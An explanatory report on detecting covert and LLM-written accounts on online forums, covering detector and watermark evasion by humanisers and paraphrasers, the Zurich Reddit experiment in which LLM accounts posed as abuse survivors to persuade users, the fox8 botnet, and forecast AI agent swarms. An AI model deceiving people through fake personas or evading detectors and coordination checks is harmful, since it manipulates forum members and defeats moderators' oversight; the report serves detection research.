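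Karr and colleagues' test also shows that detectors that miss disguised AI text can still flag people who write their own. They had an LLM polish abstracts that researchers had written themselves. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% respectively. Neither flagged any of the unpolished abstracts from the earlier period. On a forum, someone who has an LLM improve her own posts would be at greater risk of being flagged than a puppetmaster who pays for a humaniser to disguise AI text.

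Detectors can miss LLM text even when nobody has disguised it. Developers first train an LLM to continue text, most of it written by humans, and then tune this *base model* to behave like a helpful assistant. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had both versions of Llama 3 8B continue human texts from the opening sentence. GPTZero gave the base model's continuations an average 97% probability of being human, and Pangram gave them 99%. For the assistant version, the figures were 30% and 17%. Commercial detectors seem to recognise the assistant's style, which a puppetmaster doesn't need, more than machine writing in general.

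Xu and colleagues built a paraphraser from base models and found that the more times it rewrote a text, the more human the text looked, but the further its meaning drifted. In one example, ten rewrites changed the date of an incident in a news item from 2016 to November 2018, yet an automated judge still gave the result nine out of ten for keeping the meaning.

*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) found similar errors in commercial humanisers. It examined 11 tools that a public leaderboard had run on 33 LLM texts, including discussion-board posts, in October 2026. Ten of the tools changed or dropped a name or number in at least a fifth of the texts that contained one. A garbled product name would be a problem for a company advertising that product, but such errors might not matter to someone who only wants a political argument to look popular.

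On that leaderboard, seven commercial detectors gave the output of the most evasive tool an average 96% probability of being human. The least evasive tool, Undetectable AI, averaged only 13%, yet it had evaded both detectors almost completely in Karr and colleagues' test, published two months earlier. The texts, settings and detectors all differed, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. Forum operators can't infer from one such test how well a detector will do against the same tool on their own posts.

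### Why watermarks help a forum so little

A watermark lets a detector identify AI text without guessing from its style. In one common design, the LLM slightly favours a secret set of words at each step, and anyone with the key can check whether a text contains too many of them. Masrour and colleagues tested SynthID, Google's watermark, on 1,000 texts of about 150 words. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of unmarked texts, the check caught 87.6% of the marked ones. After Krishna's model had paraphrased them, it caught 5.4%, about as many as flagging 5% of texts at random would catch.

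Even a watermark that survived paraphrasing would be little help to a forum that doesn't control the generator. The forum needs the key or a checking service from the company that runs the LLM, and the puppetmaster can use a model without a watermark. Short comments also contain little of the pattern to detect. In the same test, the check missed a third of the marked texts, before any paraphrasing, when a stricter cut-off was used that wrongly flagged only 1% of unmarked texts. A forum that offers its own writing assistant is in a better position, but it can just keep a record of what the assistant wrote instead.

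### Who gains from better AI

Attackers need few resources to adapt. Kong and colleagues trained EvoBot on eight consumer graphics cards in about ten hours per community, and the imitations in Epoch AI's test needed only five samples of an author's writing. A puppetmaster can also concentrate on whatever currently works, whereas a detector has to recognize every disguise in use without flagging genuine members.

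Better models help defenders too, as Feng and colleagues found. Wang, Zhu and Chen asked Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given options, whether a human or an AI had written passages in the style of US government agencies. Jev's AUROC was 0.864 on humanised passages, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for four specialised but mostly older detectors. On unhumanised rewrites by 2026 models, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did worse than guessing, rating the LLM's text as more human than the original. But at its default cut-off, Jev labelled 24% of the human passages as AI, so a forum would need a far stricter cut-off, which would miss many more fakes.

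Defenders can also retrain their detectors. Masrour and colleagues, who work for Pangram, added humanised text to their detector's training data and reported that it then recognised the output even of humanisers it had not trained on. The added text made up less than 1% of the data. They had to leave out the clumsier tools because including them produced too many false alarms. Undetectable AI was one of the 19 tools the team examined for its 2025 paper, but when Karr and colleagues tested a later version of Pangram the following year, it missed nearly everything that tool had rewritten.

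The forum's main advantage is information that the attacker can't see or easily change. Rewriting a post doesn't change the account's IP address, device or voting record. None of these experiments gave the detector that private data, so they probably understate what a platform can do, though not what a volunteer moderator can do with public posts and a commercial text detector.

These experiments also strengthen the case for keeping a detector's scores secret. The strongest attacks often relied on such scores, and success against one detector does not always transfer to another. Xu and colleagues tested a paraphraser that other researchers had trained against free detectors, and it did little to evade GPTZero or Pangram. A forum that relies on a commercial detector loses much of this protection, because the puppetmaster can buy access to the same detector and test every post before publishing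 it.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct, since a member whose posts are removed without explanation can't contest the decision. Jabarian and Imas expect detectors' performance to keep changing and recommend regular public audits, similar to stress tests for banks. A forum could publish how often its detector is wrong without revealing the score of any particular post. Members would then know their risk of being falsely accused, and puppetmasters would get little help evading the detector.

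## Field experiments with planted accounts

An outside researcher can measure part of a forum's error rate without the forum's help by planting fake accounts and seeing which ones it removes. The researcher knows every planted account is fake, so any that the forum leaves up are misses. If the forum removes six of ten, it has missed four. A researcher who studies only caught accounts can't count these misses.

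Planting accounts measures only recall, the share of fake accounts that a filter catches. A filter that shadowbanned every newcomer would catch every planted account, and the test wouldn't show how many genuine members it had also hidden. Planted accounts also behave the way researchers expect fakes to behave, which may not be how a professional runs them. Researchers also have to deceive people who have not agreed to take part, which is why the best-known example ended in a scandal.

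### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with about 3.8 million members. People there post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers wanted to know how often an LLM could win deltas from people who did not know they were arguing with one.

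The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, outlined their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, a draft summary of the study. Software selected new posts that an LLM could answer without recent knowledge and assigned each at random to one of three set-ups. In the first, the LLM saw only the post. In the second, it also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had made from the poster's history. The third used a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas. The software generated 16 replies to each post, an LLM judge chose the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay.

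All 34 accounts were bots as well as sockpuppets, because software wrote their comments. A researcher read every comment before it was posted, and the team argued that this oversight made it misleading to call the accounts bots, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025).

In total, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. That is about 15 comments a day in a community that averages 7,000 by the researchers' own count, as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. About one in every 470 comments in the community came from these accounts.

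### What readers missed and filters caught

The experiment's draft summary says that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But Reddit shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, all within the first two weeks, according to Ho. 404 Media attributes the bans to automated spam filters.

The figure of 21 comes from the researchers, but other evidence supports it. When the moderators announced the experiment to their members, they listed 13 accounts that were still active and said that Reddit had already removed the others (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, gave no number but said the company had detected "many of these fake accounts" (Alpert and Adams, 2025, *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*).

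The readers' silence is only limited evidence that they did not suspect the accounts, because someone who suspected a comment could downvote it or scroll past without the researchers knowing. Members may also have kept quiet because of the community's Rule 3. In their announcement, the moderators said that discussing fake AI accounts under that post would not break the rule, which suggests that doing so elsewhere might have. Still, 404 Media noted that the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it, so if any member did report one of the accounts, the report did not expose the others.

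Reddit does not explain its filter's decisions, so any explanation of why it succeeded where readers failed is partly guesswork. The researchers had put nearly all their effort into the text. Each comment was the best of 16 candidates and had passed a human check, and readers are poor at spotting AI text even when told to look for it in laboratory tests. The accounts were much harder to disguise because they had little history and a single team had set them up, perhaps on shared connections or devices. Reddit's filter was already using account age and connection data in 2021.

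The filter may have removed the accounts as ordinary spam without recognising them as AI, and it might have treated 34 new accounts run by people typing their own comments much the same way. This is an advantage for a forum because this kind of detection does not get worse as LLMs write better.

### What the 13 survivors mean

Catching 21 of 34 accounts is a recall of 62%. With so few accounts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 76%. Even that range assumes that the accounts were caught or missed independently of one another, which is unlikely when one team runs them all.

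The timing is more informative. If the filter had kept catching 62% of the remaining accounts every two weeks, fewer than one of the 13 survivors, on average, would have lasted another six weeks. All 13 were still active when the researchers came forward. Either the filter is much stricter with new accounts than with established ones, or the survivors differed from the start in some way the filter did not check.

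Reddit also seems not to have realized that the 21 accounts had the same owner. If it had, it could have searched for the owner's other accounts. Alpert and Adams ask whether the 13 survived because of flaws in detection or because Reddit chose not to act. The first explanation fits better with Lee's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the company had not known about the work beforehand.

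A larger operator could make up for a 62% loss by opening more accounts. At the Zurich survival rate, it would have to open an average of 2.6 accounts to keep one. The surviving accounts each wrote roughly one comment per day. At that pace, writing 5% of the community's comments would take 300 to 450 surviving accounts, which means opening about 800 to 1,200. The survival rate might not hold at that scale, because hundreds of accounts from one source give a platform many more chances to notice something they share. Somebody would also have to review 350 comments a day, or the operator would have to skip human review. But a professional would probably be better than a university team at opening accounts that last.

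### How persuasive the comments were

The draft summary compares the share of comments that earned a delta with the share for human replies made directly to a post.

| Set-up | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLM saw only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| LLM also had guesses about the poster | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| LLM trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human replies | 3% | 2% to 3% |

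Using personal information made no clear difference, so a puppetmaster might not gain much by profiling people. The model trained to sound like the community did worst. It might have been the hardest to detect, but the experiment can't show that because no one publicly questioned any of the three.

The comparison with humans is less reliable. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts by the time they wrote the summary, but they discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people who delete their posts are also less likely to award deltas, excluding those posts raises the rate. The whole experiment earned 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. That is still well above 3%, but a fair comparison would have to treat deleted posts the same way for humans and LLMs. Alpert and Adams add that some of the posters may have been bots. The researchers decided not to publish the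 study, so it never went through the review that might have settled these questions.

### The dispute over consent

Some of the accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators objected that nobody had consented to the experiment, that the community bans undisclosed AI content, and that the researchers had switched from the approved "values based arguments" to personalised ones without going back to the university's ethics commission. The researchers also falsely told the LLM, in its instructions for guessing users' personal details, that the users had given informed consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

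The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They told members that people who know they are in an experiment do not behave as they would around real manipulators, and that the team had checked every comment for harm. The first point is a good argument for some deception, including in tests of detection, since moderators who expect planted accounts will look harder. But it doesn't explain why the accounts had to pose as abuse survivors, or why the team could not have asked the moderators first. The moderators say they would have refused. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Its ethics committee said it would coordinate with communities before such studies in future, so another test like this one is unlikely, at least from Zurich.

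### Patterns across 1,532 comments

The moderators later released an archive of the comments, giving researchers a rare collection of text known with certainty to come from a covert operation on a live forum. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used an LLM to label the rhetorical moves in 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the other person | 93% |
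| Concedes or agrees with something | 73% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a law or a study | 75% |
| Appeals to personal experience | 65% |
| Claims an identity, such as a profession or a background | 43% |

Earlier studies of human counter-arguments in the same community found that most made no claim to authority. Those that did relied on personal experience more often than on outside sources, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the planted accounts reversed the human pattern. Their comments were also unusually uniform in length, with half of them between 200 and 256 words.

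Part of the gap may arise because the human figures come from other threads. Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison within the same threads still needs to be done. The community's rules also require direct replies to challenge the post. The planted accounts posted almost exactly one comment per thread, which suggests that most were direct replies, so the rules partly account for their high rate of disagreement. Their heavy use of sources is harder to explain this way. It may be a product of the tournament, which kept whichever reply the LLM judge ranked highest and so repeatedly favoured the same kind of argument.

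Even a real difference of this size would not show whether a particular comment was planted. Suppose that 25% of human comments cite an outside source (an invented figure) and that one comment in 500 comes from a planted account. Among 100,000 comments, a detector that flagged every comment citing an outside source would catch about 150 of the 200 planted ones, but it would also flag about 25,000 written by people, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong.

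The difference would be much clearer across all of one account's comments, because evidence accumulates over many posts. But Jaidka and Ahmed knew which comments to study because the researchers who ran the experiment had disclosed it. A moderator in January 2025 would have had to guess that outside sources were worth counting, and then distinguish the planted accounts from members who often cite sources.

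### Automated accounts that gave awards

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) also planted accounts on Reddit, but for a milder purpose. They wanted to know whether small rewards change how people behave, and whether it matters if the rewards come from a bot. From April 2025 to January 2026, their accounts gave awards worth about a dollar each to users in 12 general-interest communities, with a short private message. Some messages opened with "Hi, Reddit stranger" and others with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The same software sent both kinds by operating a web browser as a person would.

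Six months after the experiment began, Reddit shadowbanned two of the "human" accounts, while the others carried on. Oda and colleagues see the bans as a sign that Reddit has become more aggressive towards bots. Recall can't be calculated without the total number of accounts, but six months is much longer than the two weeks that most of the Zurich accounts lasted. The award accounts may have lasted longer because they left no public comments for users to report or filters to score. Their profiles also said that they existed to give awards, which made their repetitive behaviour look less odd.

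Recipients were more likely to write back to the apparent humans than to the declared bots. Since the two behaved identically, the label must have made the difference. The awards did not make people post more, whether they seemed to come from a human or a bot, so the disguise mainly helped to start private conversations. These would be very useful to a scammer or a recruiter, and outsiders who study public posts would never see them.

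Oda and colleagues also considered having GPT-4 leave a public comment with each award. They dropped the idea because the comments were generic and repetitive, and they found it extremely difficult to generate varied ones that a human might believably have written. The Zurich team did not have this problem with models of a similar generation, perhaps because a specific opinion gives an LLM more material to work with than a compliment does, and because the team could discard 15 of every 16 replies.

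### Buying fakes instead of making them

Researchers can buy fake engagement from commercial sellers instead of creating their own fake accounts. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has done this repeatedly since 2019. It buys likes, comments, views and followers, and later checks how many the platforms have removed. These tests use the same accounts that real customers get, and researchers can direct them at their own posts, so they don't need to deceive anyone in an argument.

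Buying likes to test whether a platform removes them works best where anyone can see which accounts liked a post. The researcher can then track each account and notice if the seller replaces the ones that disappear, which a simple count of likes would miss. Reddit's votes are private, so a researcher who bought 100 upvotes there would see only the post's total and could not tell whether a fall in the score meant that Reddit had cancelled a bought vote or that a real reader had downvoted the post.

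## Campaigns exposed by leaks, courts and mistakes

Researchers can plant fake accounts or buy fake engagement, but to learn how a government or an agency runs a large campaign, they usually depend on somebody exposing one. A leaked mailbox or a list of accounts from a court case is the best ground truth on real operations because, unlike Kumar and colleagues' rule, it doesn't depend on how the accounts behaved online. This makes it a fair test for detectors that look for suspicious behaviour.

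The drawback is that careless campaigns are more likely to come to light. Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns are careless, and half of those are exposed, compared with one in 20 of the careful ones. The known cases would then be ten careless campaigns and four careful ones. The size of this bias depends on how campaigns are exposed. A hacker who breaks into a mailbox may expose an office that disguised its posts well, but a search for error messages posted by bots finds only those whose operators didn't check their posts.

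### A propaganda office's emails

The Chinese government has long been reputed to pay people to post in its favour. Critics call these people the "50c party", after a rumoured fee of 50 Chinese cents (about $0.08) per post. In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi Province. Workers had emailed copies of their posts to the office to claim credit for them. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 of these posts from 2,341 emails.

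Journalists, academics and Chinese internet users had mostly expected the 50c party to argue with the government's critics. To measure that expectation, King and colleagues compared the leaked posts with a sample of posts by people whom other users had accused of being 50c party members.

| Content | Posts by accused users | Leaked posts |
|---|---|---|
| Taunting foreign countries or arguing about controversial issues | 65% | Almost none |
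| Praise or suggestions without argument | 22% | 14% |
| Factual reporting | 8% | Very little |
| Cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to heroes | 5% | About 80% |

The leaked posts also came from an unexpected source. More than 200 government offices contributed 99.3% of them, and King and colleagues found no sign that bots wrote the posts or that anyone earned a fee per post. The accused users included a comedian, a lawyer and a former chief economist of the World Bank. A classifier trained on the public's suspicions would therefore have learned to flag opinionated people and miss the real operation.

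The timing of the posts revealed more than the content of any single one. They came in bursts, including more than 18,000 around a festival honouring the dead and 1,100 just after riots in Xinjiang. On the day of the riots, the office sent an email about them at 5:30 p.m., and by 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on other subjects. King and colleagues conclude that the posts were meant to distract people from events that might lead to protests.

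Workers might have reported only the posts that would please their superiors. To check, the researchers collected 167,977 posts that 498 accounts named in the emails had made on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. About half were cheerleading and only 6% were argumentative, so selective reporting does not explain the main result.

They then looked for accounts that the emails did not mention by selecting those that had commented on or forwarded a post by the district government and had ten or fewer followers. This rule picked out only 202 of the 498 known accounts, a recall of 41%. Many of the accounts it missed were the personal accounts of government employees, who posted propaganda alongside news of their children and favourite sports teams.

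To check the rule's precision, the researchers applied it across China and privately asked account owners, in flattering terms, whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official name for this work. Of those who replied, 59% of suspected members said yes, as did 57% of known members and 19% of a random comparison group. If only half the suspects had been real members, about 38% should have said yes, so the rule seems to have been very precise. But only 6.5% of people replied, and the researchers kept the sample size secret to protect those involved, so outsiders can't tell how much of the agreement was due to chance.

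King and colleagues scaled up from the emails to the whole country.

| Step | Calculation | Posts per year |
|---|---|---|
| In the emails | Direct count | 30,215 |
| In Zhanggong | Multiply by 1,031 ÷ 202, the ratio of all accounts the rule found there to those already in the emails | 154,216 |
| In Jiangxi Province | Multiply Zhanggong's 0.531 posts per internet user by about 20 million users | 10.65 million |
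| In China | Divide by Jiangxi's 14.68 million users and multiply by China's 617.58 million | 448 million |

The last two steps use different figures for the number of internet users in Jiangxi. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to the whole country would give about 328 million posts. Both totals depend on the assumption that this one district is typical of China, though King and colleagues found similar content in a sample of 100 counties.

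They estimate that 212 million of the 448 million posts went to commercial sites, which carried about 80 billion posts a year. That is about one post in 380. (The paper's figure of one in 178 seems to include posts on government sites.)

### Accounts named in a South Korean court

In December 2012, less than ten days before South Korea's presidential election, an opposition politician found an agent of the National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's spy agency, in an office that the agency was using to influence the vote. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted files, but prosecutors still recovered emails listing the agency's Twitter accounts, and a court published 1,008 account names. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) found 702 of these accounts in a 10% sample of tweets from June to December 2012.

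The NIS accounts posted mainly during office hours and less at weekends, when ordinary users posted most. Their activity dropped suddenly after the politician exposed the campaign. Of about 100,000 original tweets, 45,000 had the same text as a tweet from another NIS account. More than half of these duplicates were posted in the same second as the matching tweet, and over 85% within a minute of it.

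The agents had worked from internet cafés to hide their IP addresses. Keller and colleagues explain their carelessness elsewhere with principal–agent theory, which deals with people whose superiors can't fully observe their effort. The agents had to report how many tweets they had posted and followers they had gained. Their superiors could easily check those numbers, but not whether each invented person was convincing, so agents had good reason to paste one message into many accounts. Any organisation that manages its staff by counting posts is likely to have the same problem.

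Looking for automation would have missed most of the campaign. Keller and colleagues tested a common rule that treats any account posting more than 50 tweets a day as a bot. It flagged only 94 of the 702 known accounts, mostly ones that reposted news headlines. It also flagged 511 accounts that the researchers suspected on other grounds, and 14,522 other accounts. Even if all the suspected accounts belonged to the NIS, only 4% of the flags would have been correct. Many of the other 14,522 accounts may well have been bots, but they were unrelated to the campaign.

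The researchers found 834 more suspected accounts by looking for ones that mostly retweeted the known accounts, or that posted or retweeted the same things within the same minute. To test the method, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the known accounts and used the rest to look for them, recovering 85% on average. When they later checked the suspected accounts, fewer than 10% were still active, compared with 40% of random accounts.

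Still, some of the 834 may have been innocent. Most came from a single cluster of 730 accounts, and the court had named only 68 of those. The suspects' most common word was "journalist", and the names of news agencies also ranked high. Unrelated bots that repost headlines from the same news services would end up in the same cluster, and they may also disappear sooner than ordinary accounts.

### Coordination detection, step by step

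Keller and colleagues' method is an example of coordination detection. Like Kumar and colleagues' pair matching, coordination detection compares accounts with one another, but it looks for whole groups and can start without a known fake account. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) sets out the usual steps.

The first step is to choose a type of action and list who did what. On an imaginary forum, the software records which web pages each account links to. Two accounts that link to the same rarely linked page have more in common than two that link to the same popular one. One simple way to reflect this is, for each page a pair of accounts shares, to give the pair one point divided by the number of accounts that linked to that page.

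| Page | Accounts that linked to it | Points per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Football league table | 200, including A, D and E | 0.005 |
| Mattress review | A, B, C and D | 0.25 |
| Article about sleep | A, B and C | 0.33 |
| Mattress discount page | A and B | 0.5 |

The second step is to add up the points. A and B score 1.08, and C scores 0.58 with each of them. D scores about 0.25 with each of the three, and E scores almost nothing with any of the others.

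The software then applies a threshold. At 0.5, it groups A, B and C into a cluster and leaves out D, who may just have liked the mattress. A threshold of 0.2 would include D, and a threshold of 1 would exclude C. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* recommends strict filtering when false positives would do serious harm, although this misses more fakes. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) describes a simpler filter that drops every pair that shared an item only once. Here it would keep the pair A and D, because both accounts linked to the popular football table as well as the mattress review.

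Finally, a human moderator inspects the clusters and might find that A, B and C opened their accounts in the same week and have only discussed mattresses, or that they are longtime members who met in a thread about back pain.

Starting from shared items also saves the software from comparing every pair of accounts. If four accounts linked to a page, the software has only six pairs to compare for that page.

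A fixed threshold for overlap is unfair to people who post a lot, because they overlap more with others by chance. If two members each link to a random 100 of the same 1,000 pages, they will share about ten. If each links to only 20, they will share 0.4 on average, so sharing ten would be very unlikely by chance. Researchers therefore compare the observed overlap with a *null model*, which calculates the overlap expected if accounts acted independently. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) applies this idea to several types of shared action at once.

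### Fans and activists

A null model can rule out chance as the explanation for matching posts, but not a shared interest. When a football club's tickets go on sale, hundreds of fans may post the same link within a minute because they all received the same announcement. Activists may paste a text that their organisation gave them. Both groups are coordinated, but they consist of genuine people, most of whom would gladly explain why they posted. If they share the same links at the same times as sockpuppets do, no statistical test on shared links can tell them apart.

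Shorter time windows reduce false positives. In the Korean data, the number of suspects hardly changed as Keller and colleagues widened the window from a second to several minutes. At around ten minutes, the method began to flag many ordinary users who followed the same accounts or had posted the same common phrase.

Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, tested the method on campaigns that Twitter had disclosed and on the Korean one. They linked accounts that had posted or retweeted the same thing within a minute, requiring at least ten shared retweets. On average, this found 74% of the accounts in each of the 33 largest campaigns. It found more than 80% of the accounts in the Russian campaign aimed at the United States in 2016, while flagging about 1% of a comparison group of ordinary users. The researchers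 matched these users to the campaign accounts by location and activity, and in a second test by hashtags too, which made the comparison demanding.

They also tried the method on a German campaign in which people encouraged one another to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Although some participants openly coordinated, they showed about as little synchrony as random users. That is reassuring, but those participants wrote personal messages, and a campaign whose supporters paste a standard text could look much more like astroturfing.

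The accounts that Twitter disclosed may not be a fair sample either. Twitter did not reveal how it found them, and if it used similar methods, the 74% is too high. Schoch and colleagues doubt that it did, because Twitter released one Iranian network in batches months apart even though accounts in different batches had posted the same messages together. A search for such repeats should have found those accounts at the same time.

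If 1% of accounts belonged to a campaign, a method with 74% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct in about 43% of its flags. The false-positive rate would probably also rise on a whole platform, because Schoch and colleagues flagged an ordinary user who matched anyone else in the comparison group, and a group a hundred times larger offers many more chances for an accidental match.

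### The fox8 botnet

Operators who use LLMs can make new kinds of mistakes, such as letting a bot post whatever the model returns, including refusals. In early 2023, ChatGPT's refusals often included the phrase "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. When they checked 100 of the accounts by hand, 76 seemed to be people sharing or discussing ChatGPT's output.

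Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. The sites had the same design and IP address, and someone registered all three domains within two days. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of them and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites. The accounts promoted cryptocurrency, used stolen selfies and followed one another. The search began with accounts that had posted a refusal, so the count leaves out any fox8 bot that had never posted one.

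Botometer's recall on the fox8 bots was close to zero. GPTZero gave nearly every tweet, including the refusals, almost no chance of coming from an LLM. OpenAI's detector did better on single tweets, so Yang and Menczer averaged its scores for each account. On an equal mix of fox8 bots and older human accounts, the best cut-off gave an F1 score of 0.84.

They then applied the same cut-off to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 (41%). When they inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused some of the errors, since even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the cut-off.

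Most of the detector's false positives in the field probably come from a weakness it already had in the laboratory. If the scores followed a bell curve, the published averages imply that the cut-off caught about 97% of the bots and wrongly flagged about a third of the humans. Those error rates give an F1 score of 0.84 when half the accounts are bots, but if only 1% were bots, fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

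These are the bots in Fox8-23, the dataset on which TRACE-Bot scored so well. Most of their accounts were more than seven years old, so TRACE-Bot probably did more than separate new accounts from old ones. But its score comes from one network whose operator forgot to filter out refusals. Yang and Menczer warn that a simple keyword filter would have prevented the mistake, and that other operators may be more careful.

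Coordination would have been a better clue than style. Fox8 accounts shared links and hashtags, and a pair of them was about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair of other accounts that had posted the phrase. Yang and Menczer note that these signals might not identify other LLM botnets, because their operators may organize them differently.

### What LLM agents change

In all three cases, people or simple programs produced the patterns that gave the campaign away. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect LLM agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, to remove many of these patterns. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of such agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt to how people react, need little human oversight, and can work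 across platforms. A swarm could reword each message and give every account its own posting rhythm, which would defeat a search for identical posts made within a minute of each other. It would also avoid the Korean agency's problem with its staff, since an LLM can easily invent a distinct person.

Much of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say they separate documented trends from projections. A swarm would still have to promote something, just as paid editing rings on Wikipedia have to keep working on their clients' articles. In the mattress example, if each account posts in 20 of the month's 100 mattress threads, any two will both post in about four of them. Two members who each choose 20 threads at random from all 10,000 on the forum will almost never post in the same one.

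But two real mattress enthusiasts would also both post in about four of the same threads. Once the wording and timing vary, the software has to rely on shared topics and targets, which real fans also have in common. The puppetmaster can weaken even this evidence by having each account recommend the mattress only once and otherwise post about other subjects. Making 100 recommendations would then take 100 accounts instead of five. LLMs make the extra posts easy to produce, but each account still has to get past the platform's checks.

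Agents may not even need instructions from a central organiser. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulated an influence operation in which LLM agents promoted a hashtag among artificial users. Agents given minimal information about their fellow agents coordinated nearly as strongly as those allowed to plan together. A real operation that worked this way would leave no record of daily orders like those in the Korean case. Its accounts would still coordinate in public, although a simulation can't show how visible that would be among real users.

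So far, many operators of LLM agents haven't tried to hide. On the platform for AI agents mentioned earlier, the most common giveaway was a run of posts less than a second apart. But that platform welcomes AI accounts, so their owners had little reason to space out the posts.

Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously search for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits. They acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns also come in bursts and attackers could train swarms to imitate this pattern. They don't expect any defence to stop every deceptive campaign, so they aim to make such campaigns more expensive and easier to discover.

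### What AI companies can see

An operator who uses a commercial LLM also leaves records with the company that runs it. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. One had generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. Many Americans sincerely hold that view, so a forum could not have identified the campaign's comments from their content alone, but OpenAI could see one group of its customers producing them.

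OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation. The operators had built a supposed research institute in Israel, with a website full of copied academic work and an index that rated Russia favourably. The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences.

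OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers an Iranian operation with invented journalists and a Russian one in Latin America. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Reports to superiors also exposed the Zhanggong office and helped explain the Korean agents' behaviour. Campaign staff have to prove to someone that they are working, and the reports they write to do so can be easier to find than the campaign itself.

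These disclosures have their own bias. OpenAI can catch only people who use its models, and it cannot detect a puppetmaster who runs an open-weight model on private computers. Even a perfect detector of LLM text would have missed much of the Latin American operation. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operation's front organisation had hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was their original work.

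## Undisclosed paid posts: why payment leaves so little to detect

A campaign that hires real people to write in their own words, as the Russian operation in Latin America did, avoids most of the detection methods described so far. Companies that want praise on a forum can do the same. Dana's mattress recommendations are deceptive only because a company pays her $20 for each one, and her posts may contain no sign of the payment.

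### When a fan and a paid member write the same thing

Suppose 1,000 members of a forum praise the same mattress in a year, and the company has paid 20 of them. One post says, "Two years in, and my back has stopped hurting." If paid and unpaid members are equally likely to write this, reading the post doesn't change the 2% chance that the company paid its author. If the same is true of everything they write, no text detector can do better than guessing, however many posts it collects from each account.

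Payment may still change how people behave. Someone paid per post has a reason to post more often and to leave out the mattress's faults. Suppose all 20 paid members recommend the mattress at least ten times a year, and only 2% of the 980 unpaid members do. A search for accounts with at least ten recommendations would find all the paid members, along with about 20 unpaid ones. The company could avoid this search by paying more people to post less often.

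Dana may also like her mattress. Proving that she owns it and sleeps well on it would not show whether anyone pays her to mention it.

### A test on knife forums

In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, looked for signs of paid posting in 51,129 comments from six Reddit communities about knives. Vijeh used a small language model to pick out brand names, and counted any post with a phrase such as "should I buy" or "best knife" as the start of a buying thread, where a recommendation is most likely to affect a purchase.

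Vijeh then scored the 987 accounts with at least ten comments by how often they named a brand, with higher scores for accounts that kept naming the same one. The top 5% consisted of 49 accounts. If a company were paying a few accounts to promote its knives, those accounts should write an unusually large share of the brand mentions in buying threads.

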